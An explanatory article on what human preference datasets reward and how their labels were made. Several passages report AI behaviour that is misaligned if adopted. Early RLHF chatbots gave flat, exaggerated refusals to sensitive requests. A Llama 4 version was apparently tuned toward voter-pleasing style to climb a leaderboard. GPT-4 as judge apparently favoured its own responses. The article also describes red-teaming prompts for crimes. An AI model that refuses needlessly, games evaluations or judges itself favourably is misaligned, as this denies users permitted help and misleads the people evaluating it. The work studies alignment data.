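Picking the worse response let workers explore how badly the model could behave, but it also pushed each conversation further toward harm. Bai and colleagues later considered this a mistake. After the first turn, the model could learn from the labels what to avoid, but they gave little guidance on how to answer a harmful request well, such as by explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of the plan. A flat refusal was enough for a high score, and some of their early chatbots gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team had first asked workers to pick the least harmful response, but some found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding its absence, and they made errors.

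For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic changed its instructions and told workers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones. The researchers suspected that the change lowered the scores of the model they had trained to be both helpful and harmless. If so, the meaning of "harmless" in HH-RLHF partly reflects how Anthropic set up the task.

Bai and colleagues write that they didn't aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words. But the longer instructions for the helpfulness task do define a good deal. The assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, get to the point, stay polite, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In one example, a cat owner asks how to introduce a new dog to the cat. A reply that calls the animals cute and asks for a description is friendly but too indirect. The best reply advises a slow, controlled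 introduction and suggests a vet or trainer if there are serious problems.

The basic instruction for red-teaming was to get the assistant to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. A later message to the select workers added that they could count confident factual errors as harmful.

Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters and were collected in three stages. The first used a language model trained to behave as if its prompt included sample conversations with a good assistant. In the second, this model usually generated 16 responses at a time, and a reward model selected among them. The third used chatbots already trained with reinforcement learning on the earlier labels.

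| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Chatbots after reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

Almost all the judgments of harm therefore concern the earliest and weakest model. Nearly two thirds of the judgments of helpfulness concern better ones.

### What HH-RLHF rewards

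Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to the two tasks together. They found 24 features with reliable descriptions, 15 of which significantly predicted the workers' choices. The table lists the features most relevant to help and harm, and its last column gives the share of pairs that each feature separates.

| Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
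| No usable advice for doing harm | +14 | 9% |
| Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Specific details, such as targeted clarifying questions, suggestions or resources | +6 | 5% |
| Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
| Asks for clarification instead of giving advice | +3 | 9% |
| Apologizes, refuses or makes small talk without addressing the prompt | −3 | 26% |
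| Complies or engages with the topic instead of deflecting | −4 | 9% |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |

In HH-RLHF, a response that engages with a violent or illegal request wins about 43% of the time against one of equal length that refuses. Uncertainty and deflection lower a response's chance of winning just as much, and they affect more than twice as many pairs, so they account for more of the dataset's overall pattern.

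That seems to contradict the instructions, which asked workers to reward an "appropriately humble" assistant. In one of their examples, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. An invented exact price is a terrible response, a plain admission that the assistant can't search the internet is a good one, and that admission followed by a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars is the best. A worker who preferred the estimate to the plain admission would be following the instructions, and one who preferred the invented price would be breaking them, but WIMHF might count both choices as preferences against expressing uncertainty. A reward model might not distinguish them either. Movva and colleagues connect the penalty to earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

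They also summarize the dataset as consistently penalizing clarifying questions, which is too simple. Direct advice beats clarifying questions by 7 points, and generic requests to hear more do slightly worse than their alternatives. But responses with targeted questions or other specific details gain 6 points, and asking "why" gains 4. Even asking for clarification instead of giving advice has a small positive effect. Nine of the 24 features weren't significant, so some of these small effects may be zero, but the results still don't show a general penalty on questions.

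The positive effect of "why" may come from red-teaming. If a user wants to hurt someone, asking why is a gentle way of not helping. When Movva and colleagues reran the method with different random seeds, one of the resulting features was questioning the user's motives instead of addressing the request.

The two tasks may also explain two seemingly contradictory results in the table: responses lose slightly when they comply with the user and when they fail to address the prompt. Workers should usually prefer compliance in helpfulness conversations and reject it in red-teaming ones, so the average over both can be near zero even if workers had strong preferences in each. Bai and colleagues saw the same opposition in their reward models. Those trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other, although those trained on a mixture could learn both.

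WIMHF can't fully capture this, because its features describe the responses without the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the features predict preferences with an AUC of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A reward model given the whole conversation reaches 0.789, so the features capture only 30% of its advantage over chance, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena. Auditing each task separately would probably reveal larger effects, and the pooled figures are best read as a partial profile.

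### Label noise and harmful winners

The labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

A rough calculation shows what 63% could mean. Suppose every pair had one right answer, and the researchers and workers missed it equally often and independently. If each side erred with probability e, they would agree with probability

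$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

This equals 0.63 when e is about 0.25, so each side would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Random errors multiply a difference in win rates by 1 − 2e, here about one half. The measured effect of −14 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests could then come from a preference nearly twice as strong. But some of the disagreement surely concerns taste, where there is no right answer.

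Labels also became harder to predict as the responses improved. The last reward model correctly predicted 74% of the choices between responses from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Differences between two good answers are harder to judge, so equally careful workers can give noisier labels when the chatbot is better.

However, low accuracy in a reward model isn't a reliable measure of label errors. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. The best model's AUC rose to 0.84 when they added measurements of the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. Since all four measurements come from the same text, the models had missed patterns in it, and the first result can't have been due to noise alone.

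Even with perfect labels, a chosen response could be harmful, because it only has to be better than the other response in its pair. If both responses in a red-teaming pair help with a crime, the less harmful one is still the chosen one. Such pairs are likely in conversations that workers steer toward harm, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many there are.

The WIMHF results imply that in roughly 4% of the dataset's pairs, the chosen response engages with a violent or illegal request and the rejected one does not. Pairs in which only one response engages make up about 9% of the dataset, and the engaging response wins around 43% of them. The estimate depends on an imperfect description of the feature. It may include innocent cases, because Anthropic encouraged workers to request things that only sound bad, such as making an email full of curses friendly, but it leaves out pairs in which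 both responses are harmful. A developer who uses all the chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning would therefore train the model to imitate some harmful answers.

### How PKU-SafeRLHF separates help from harm

Ji and colleagues began with a list of 19 categories of harm, including violence, drugs, cybercrime, copyright and animal abuse. For each category they wrote guidelines and selected 30 example questions. They then had language models write new questions in sets of three, ranging from minor to severe harm. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. Most of these came from Alpaca3-70B, a model the team had trained to follow instructions, and the rest from an "uncensored" model.

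The team also used Alpaca3-70B to add plausible backstories to prompts. In one example they gave the model, the backstory added to a question about secretly discharging industrial wastewater into a river involves a factory owner who complains about treatment fees. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, people wrote many of the harmful prompts during live conversations, where they could react to the model's last answer.

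The responses come from three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that were trained to follow instructions on a public dataset. Ji and colleagues chose not to use ready-made chat models. For each prompt, they generated one response and then ten more. They kept the three least similar to the first, discarded any garbled text, and paired the first response with one of the remaining ones at random. As a result, the two responses in a pair differ more than two ordinary samples would.

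PKU-SafeRLHF's labelers were 28 full-time workers who had experience annotating text for commercial language models. They earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. GPT-4 first suggested labels with an analysis, and the workers then decided in two steps.

First, the workers labeled each response by itself. A response counts as safe if it poses no risk in any of the 19 categories, even if the question was dangerous. The workers also gave each unsafe response a severity level. Minor harm breaks no law, and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm requires the government or professionals to step in. Severe harm threatens whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

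Next, they compared the two responses. For helpfulness, the guidelines put accuracy first, followed by how much relevant information a response gives, how concise it is and how well it follows instructions. Safety is a separate dimension, so accurate instructions for building a bomb would get perfect marks on all the others. In one example, the guidelines rank the shorter of two sets of directions for stealing corporate secrets higher. For harmlessness, workers picked the safer response, even if both had the same severity level.

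The workers didn't always judge helpfulness separately from harm. In one published example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A explains how to do it, while B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The workers labeled B both less harmful and more helpful, although only A answers the question. They may have thought that legal advice serves the user better. Whether or not they did, their idea of helpfulness included some concern about harm.

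The safety rules also contain positions on contested questions, which makes them values in the narrow sense. Their national security category includes subverting the government and splitting the country. Private discussion of "reactionary topics" counts as a minor harm, and organizing an unauthorized medium-sized protest counts as a moderate one. In one worked example, a user asks how to protest against the government, and a response that suggests a demonstration, fake accounts and misleading posts is rated moderately harmful. Many people in any country would object to the fake accounts and misleading posts. But the rule on unauthorized protests applies even without deception, and people in countries with a strong tradition of protest might reject it.

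PKU-SafeRLHF's workers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 82.3% of the time. These rates are much higher than the 63% for HH-RLHF but not directly comparable to it, because Ji and colleagues gave their workers GPT-4's suggestions and sent back batches that failed inspection. GPT-4 checked a fifth of the labeled data, with a pass mark of 80%, and people then checked smaller samples, with a pass mark of 85%. These steps probably reduced careless errors, but they also moved the labels toward the views of GPT-4 and the research team, so the high agreement doesn't show that 28 people reached the same judgment independently.

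### What PKU-SafeRLHF's combined labels reward

PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third that combines the two. Movva and colleagues used the combined label and found 16 features with reliable descriptions, seven of which significantly predicted that label.

| Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Long, reflective essay instead of a concise, direct answer | +10 | 12% |
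| Definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| Recommends formal, institutional measures | +8 | 11% |
| Hedging and tentative language | +3 | 12% |
| Brief, minimal reply | −11 | 12% |
| Fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing | −21 | 16% |
| Brief reply without explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
| Advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing without getting caught | −30 | 19% |
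| Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

(The network learned two features about harmful requests, so nearly the same description appears twice.)

The largest effect in PKU-SafeRLHF is the penalty for fulfilling a harmful request, which is far stronger than in HH-RLHF. A response that fulfills one wins only about a third of the time against a refusal of the same length. The two responses differ on this feature in 27% of pairs, which is unsurprising because Ji and colleagues built the dataset from harmful prompts. Those prompts probably also explain why concealment became a separate feature. In many of the published examples, users ask how to do something without leaving evidence or being discovered, and only some responses explain how.

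Brief replies without guidance lose 28 points, so the labels don't simply favor refusal. WIMHF holds length constant, so brevity alone doesn't explain the loss. A likely reason is that the guidelines favor refusals that offer guidance. When a user asks how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, the guidelines rate "Sorry, I can't help you" below a refusal that explains the danger and says what to do if acid touches the skin. Rewarding such refusals is closer to what Bai and colleagues wanted than the flat refusals their own process encouraged.

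The +9 for definitive answers is weak evidence that the dataset rewards confidence in general. It may reflect firm advice to take a legal route, since a confident answer that helped with the crime would usually lose. Hedging language also has a small positive effect, and fewer than half the features are significant.

The combined label doesn't show why a worker preferred one response to another. Movva and colleagues describe it as an aggregate of several attributes, but Ji and colleagues say that workers made the overall judgment from scratch. If so, no formula links it to the other two labels, and each worker decided how much safety to give up for how much help. When a harmful response beats a refusal, the worker may have thought that the extra help outweighed a minor harm, found the refusal incoherent, or clicked the wrong button. With separate labels, an auditor could at least see whether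 help and safety pointed in opposite directions. The penalty for brief replies probably comes from judgments of helpfulness, but an auditor can't confirm this from the combined label.

Separate labels also change how a developer can train on the data. Ji and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The chatbot then learned to maximize

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(\text{helpfulness} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost}\right)$$

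λ is the weight given to harm in training. The developer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm raises λ while the chatbot's responses exceed that limit and lowers it once they are within it. When workers give a single label that combines help and harm, their choices have already set this weight, perhaps inconsistently.

Ji and colleagues trained chatbots from three starting models and measured how often each chatbot beat the model it started from. Those trained on separate labels had higher win rates than those trained on combined labels in all six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 5.9 percentage points. For the chatbot based on Llama 2, the win rate on helpfulness was 87.4% with separate labels and 84.3% with combined ones, and on harmlessness it was 94.0% and 88.6%. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

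Separate scores can let a user adjust the balance between goals after training, but only if the chatbot learns to respond to the weight given to each goal. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, train a chatbot that reads these weights as part of its prompt. They found that an earlier method of this kind often produced responses with similar scores even when the weights differed.

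### One harmful prompt under both protocols

Another published example from PKU-SafeRLHF shows how the two protocols differ. A user asks for the best way to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails. Response A is fuller and explains how a skilled intruder avoids leaving traces, while Response B gives a shorter list of methods. The workers labeled both as severe harm, under national security and cybercrime. They judged A more helpful and B less harmful.

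If an HH-RLHF worker had written the same prompt and received the same two responses, Anthropic's instructions would probably have led to what the first two rows of the table show.

| Protocol | What the worker decides | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming | Which response is more harmful? | A, so B becomes the chosen response |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Which response is more helpful and honest? | Perhaps no usable label |
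| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels | Is each response safe? Which is more helpful, and which is less harmful? | Both unsafe; A more helpful, B less harmful |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, combined label | Which response is better overall? | A or B, depending on how the worker weighs help against harm |

The second row is uncertain because the helpfulness instructions say that the assistant should refuse such a request, and neither response does. The instructions also tell workers to choose a button near the middle when two responses are equally unhelpful, especially if both have serious problems. Since Anthropic left out the weakest preferences, this pair might not have entered the dataset.

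In the red-teaming version, B is the chosen response even though it is a plan for a serious crime. A reward model with score r learns from the pair by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 2 for B and 1 for A fit the label exactly as well as −8 and −9, so the pair gives the model no reason to score B as a bad answer.

The cost model in PKU-SafeRLHF also learns from the label on each response. For a harmful response y with cost C(y), its training minimizes

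$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y)\big)$$

which is small only when the cost is well above zero. For a safe response the sign flips, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe. Costs of 2 for A and 1 for B would fit the labels fairly well, while −8 and −9 would fit very badly, even though the difference between them is the same. From this one pair, the cost model can learn that A is worse than B and that both are unacceptable. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF can learn the second lesson only from other pairs, in which a refusal beat a similar plan.

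## Chatbot Arena and Reddit: votes from unpaid users

The workers who labeled HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had written instructions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and readers of the discussion site Reddit are unpaid and decide for themselves what makes an answer good. In the resulting Arena dataset, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of being preferred more than any other feature that WIMHF found.

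### How an Arena vote comes about

A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor can keep chatting with both or vote right away for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues thought it would be hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many people, so they asked only which answer is better, without defining "better".

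Arena voters usually want what they ask for, unlike Anthropic's red-teaming workers, who requested things like help with a bank robbery because it was their job. An Arena visitor who requests an erotic story probably hopes to read one, although some visitors are only testing the models.

Chatbot Arena collects little information about its voters. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Chen and colleagues counted 1.8 million votes from about 492,000 network addresses between May 2023 and August 2024, an average of fewer than four votes each. But among votes on models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of addresses, roughly 4,000, cast 22%. Voters chose no winner in more than a third of all votes. They declared a tie in 18.7% and rated both answers bad in 17.0%.

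We know more about the prompts. In the first 240,000 votes, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, math and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of the total. An automatic moderation filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons and verify facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The comparisons were fairly easy to judge because each matched GPT-4 Turbo against a clearly weaker model.

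The public datasets are samples from this stream of votes. Chatbot Arena followed the 33,000 conversations from 2023 with a release of about 55,000 in 2024 and another of 100,000, which visitors had held between June and August 2024. The site, now called Arena, then published the 140,000 conversations from 2025. The log that Chen and colleagues used is much larger, but it contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can train a reward model on it or search it for features of the text.

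### Two audits of the Arena votes

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to the two largest releases that include text, after removing non-English prompts. They found 22 features with reliable descriptions, seven of which significantly predicted the votes. The table shows the largest effects, along with some smaller ones that relate to refusal and may be zero.

| Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
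|---|---|---|
| Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Requested creative content without disclaimers or commentary | +5 | 18% |
| Explicit or erotic content instead of a refusal | +1 | 8% |
| Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4 | 11% |
| Generic one-sentence refusal | −8 | 4% |
| No sexual or intimate roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
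| Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Findeis and colleagues measured their 40 fixed traits on 10,000 English conversations from the release of 100,000. The two audits therefore use different methods but partly the same votes. These are the five traits that the votes reward most and the five they penalize most:

| Rewarded trait | Strength | Penalized trait | Strength |
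|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Both methods find that voters choose well-formatted answers and reject evasive ones. Verbosity and factual correctness appear only in the second table, because WIMHF holds length constant and leaves out questions with objectively right answers.

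The 0.11 for factual correctness is also weaker evidence than it looks. A language model judged which answer was more correct, and it often disagreed on this trait with the researchers who checked its work. The responses it marked for correctness also tended to be the ones it marked for structure, verbosity, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues say that these traits may really occur together, but that the model's own biases may exaggerate the link. If they do, part of the 0.11 reflects voters' preference for answers that sound thorough.

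### Why refusal scores −31 in one audit and −0.05 in the other

The two figures for refusal look contradictory, but strength also counts how common a feature is, and most visitors never ask for anything a model would refuse. WIMHF's refusal feature separates 16% of pairs, and multiplying its effect by that share gives

$$-0.31 \times 0.16 \approx -0.05$$

which is the strength that Findeis and colleagues report. The match is partly luck, because the samples differ and only WIMHF adjusts for length, but it shows that the figures are compatible. By the same calculation, Markdown gets 0.19 × 0.45, or about 0.09, so it affects more votes overall than refusal does.

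The penalty for an explicit refusal may be larger than 31 points. A language model labeled only 8.8% of the Arena pairs as containing one, so at least 45% of the pairs that WIMHF's feature separates must involve something milder, such as an evasive answer. If explicit refusals are about as common in the sample from Findeis and colleagues, a strength of −0.05 would mean that explicit refusals win only around 22% of the time.

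### A taste for harmful content, or annoyance at refusals?

Movva and colleagues report that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the rejected responses correctly refused toxic requests, while the chosen ones often supplied unsafe content. The prompts in their four published examples all ask for fiction, mostly with sexual or fetish themes, and one involves a character who is a minor. In the refusals, the model politely apologizes, says it can't help or isn't comfortable, and sometimes explains why. The chosen responses contain the requested scene, though some of the excerpts only hint at the theme.

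These are the most extreme cases, so we can't infer from them what happened in the rest of the 16%. The moderation filter flagged only 3% of requests in the earlier Arena data. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that many of the penalized responses refused or sidestepped requests that a filter would have allowed. Cautious framing also loses 21 points, and a disclaimer can irritate someone who asked for nothing harmful.

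*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives some support to the idea that people dislike refusals as such. In its experiment, participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which the chatbot helps with part of the request. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' judgments of whether it had behaved ethically, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A voter who rejects a flat refusal may therefore object to its manner, and might have accepted a response that declined only the harmful part.

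Annoyance at refusals doesn't fully explain the votes, however, because responses with sexual content tend to win even when neither model refuses. Responses without sexual content lose 14 points, and this effect didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused. It also persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature.

The check applies only to the 14 points for sexual content, not the 31 points for refusals, because it removes the pairs that contain refusals. A direct test would be to sort the refusals by whether the request was harmful and compare the penalties for the two groups. A much larger penalty for needless refusals would suggest that voters are annoyed by them, while equal penalties would suggest that voters don't care whether a refusal is justified.

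Giving explicit content instead of refusing gains only one point in the table, which also fits poorly with a general taste for explicit material. WIMHF's descriptions are approximate, though, so this feature may cover something narrower than its name suggests. Most likely, people who request sexual or offensive material want to get it, and many others dislike being refused for no good reason. Both groups vote for the model that complied, and the dataset doesn't record which reason was behind a vote.

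### The operators' corrections for style

Arena's leaderboard ranks models by their votes, so a model can climb it by writing longer or better-formatted answers. The operators' first correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and each γ_k is the weight of one style feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature f, LMSYS calculates

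$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and rescales the result to get z_k. The division makes differences relative. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the fraction is 0.02, but they matter between 20 and 40, where it is 0.33.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for length, since answers with lists are longer. After correction for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

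These small weights for formatting seem to conflict with WIMHF's estimate of +19 for Markdown, which also holds length constant. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, raising all three formatting features by one unit would increase a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. In WIMHF's estimate, a response with more Markdown wins roughly 59.5% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that LMSYS's formula has a term for each model and WIMHF's doesn't. If the best models also use the most Markdown, WIMHF will attribute to Markdown some of the wins that came from better content, while LMSYS's formula will attribute them to the models. But if a model wins partly because it always formats its answers, LMSYS's formula may attribute too much to the model. The methods also measure formatting and length differently. The +19 fairly describes what a reward model could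 learn from the data, but it probably overstates how much voters care about headings and lists.

LMSYS warns that its own estimates are also observational. A longer answer may win because it works through the problem step by step, in which case correcting for length removes credit the model deserved.

Movva and colleagues tried to correct for refusals by reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then recalculated the ratings on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50. Reversing the votes assumes that every one of those refusals deserved to win, which is a stronger assumption than removing the pairs would have required.

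### The correction for tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and tone. A language model classified the tone of each response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's prompt. The weights show that voters mildly preferred warmer responses.

| Tone of the response | Weight in the formula | Win rate against a neutral response |
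|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

Emojis had almost no effect, with a weight of −0.004. Surprisingly, very negative responses beat neutral ones, and beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and vote for the model that does.

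The raw win rates in the last column suggest a larger effect of tone than the weights do. LMArena noticed that newer models were more expressive than older ones, so cheerful responses may often have won because better models wrote them. Correcting for tone still lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which was more restrained.

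### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, a different version appeared on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users noticed that the two behaved differently, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also added the public version to the site and changed its rules for model makers.

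Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to measure the difference. They gave the public version the same prompts and had a language model compare each pair of answers on the 40 traits.

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
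| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was wordier at least 97% of the time. Most of the changes are in the direction voters prefer, toward longer, warmer answers with more formatting. These preferences are modest, with a strength of only 0.16 for verbosity, but a developer who wants votes has a reason to use even a small advantage in every answer.

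Meta's training data for this version isn't public, so the comparison can't show that Meta trained it on Arena votes. It does show how far a model can shift toward what voters favor. Other developers had a chance to do something similar, because they also tested versions privately on the site without disclosing it, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes. Newer Arena data may therefore contain many responses from models that developers had already adapted to Arena's voters.

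### Reddit votes in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit posts and comments, with no chatbot responses. Each prompt is a post that asks a question or requests advice, and the responses are comments that other people wrote underneath. Readers can vote each comment up or down, and in each pair of comments on the same post, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The creators kept only pairs in which the preferred comment was not the earlier of the two, because early comments have more time to collect votes.

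Unlike Arena voters, most Reddit voters did not ask the question, and none of them has to compare the two comments in a pair. A reader may upvote one comment without seeing the other, so the preference in each pair is a total of many separate reactions. Readers may also upvote a comment because it is funny or because they agree with it, whether or not it would help the person who asked.

Movva and colleagues used the second version of the dataset and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They took no more than 1,000 examples from each subreddit (topic forum) to keep the largest ones from dominating. A reward model trained on these pairs reached an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.716 on Arena. The upvote filter probably helped, since it removes close contests.

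They found 25 features with reliable descriptions, 12 of which significantly predicted the votes.

| Feature of the comment | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
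| General advice or instructions, not personal anecdotes | +7 | 23% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Asks the user no follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Detailed, multi-sentence response with explanations | −10 | 30% |
| Brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

The two largest effects, one favoring concise advice and the other long explanations, may not conflict, because each feature is contrasted with something different. Concise advice may win mainly against comments that ask for more information, and a long anecdote may win against comments that say very little. The results for personal anecdotes are just as hard to interpret, because anecdotes gain in two rows and lose in a third. The results for slang, definitive answers and encouragement are clearer and suggest that readers like comments that sound like a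 confident, friendly person talking.

None of the 25 features concerns refusal. The dataset has few refusals for readers to vote on because a Reddit user who doesn't want to help can just not comment, while a chatbot has to respond to every prompt. A reward model trained only on these pairs would learn almost nothing about when an assistant should decline.

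## UltraFeedback and HelpSteer: scores given against written criteria

Unlike the voters on Chatbot Arena and Reddit, the labelers of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer worked from written criteria, so some of the values behind these datasets are explicit. Their labels can still favor qualities that the criteria don't mention. Many training methods need pairs of responses, so someone has to turn the scores into choices, which means deciding how much each criterion counts.

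### UltraFeedback's prompts and responses

Cui and colleagues took their 63,967 prompts from six public collections. They sampled 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. Most of the rest come from FLAN, a large collection of standard language-processing tasks. The two smallest sources are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises.

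For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise, high scores might have reflected writing style.

UltraFeedback also gave each model a randomly chosen instruction about how to behave. One was to use words like "I guess" and "perhaps" when unsure, and another was to write content that was positive, interesting and engaging. Some responses therefore hedge on instruction. This makes a preference for hedging measurable, but GPT-4 scored the responses by a separate set of criteria.

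Two of those criteria, truthfulness and honesty, are easy to confuse. A truthful response matches the facts and the prompt, while an honest one expresses the model's level of confidence and any gaps in its knowledge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline built on the same instructions, swaps the original labels, putting the instruction about expressing uncertainty under "truthfulness" and the one about never making up facts under "honesty".

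### How GPT-4 scored the responses

GPT-4 scored all four responses to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of every score and gave a reason for each one it assigned. Instruction-following covers the goal of the task and any restrictions on style, format or method. On that scale, a 1 means "Irrelevant", a 4 means "Almost There" and a 5 means "Comprehensive Compliance".

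One published example shows how GPT-4's scores can reflect a preference that isn't in the written criteria. A user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a short answer from Falcon-40B a 3 and its own, somewhat longer answer a 4. It took points off both for a lack of detail, although the user hadn't asked for detail and the criterion doesn't mention it. The two longest answers, from Llama 2 and UltraLM, both got a 5. A single example can't establish a pattern, but Cui and colleagues warn that language models can be biased toward certain response lengths and styles.

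GPT-4 also judged its own responses, and the GPT models had the highest average scores on all four aspects. They may have been the best models, but the HelpSteer3-Preference paper (Wang et al.) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

In a separate step, GPT-4, in the role of a teacher, critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The instructions name the four aspects but describe only the ends of the scale, as worst and best. UltraFeedback therefore contains two measures of a response's general quality: the mean of the four aspect scores and this overall score.

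Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the mean scores and another on the overall scores, mixing each with the same other datasets, and tested both on four sets of human choices. On three sets, the results were within about one percentage point. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, the model trained on means matched the human choice 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. Showing GPT-4 four responses side by side may have kept its standards more consistent.

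### The five attributes in HelpSteer

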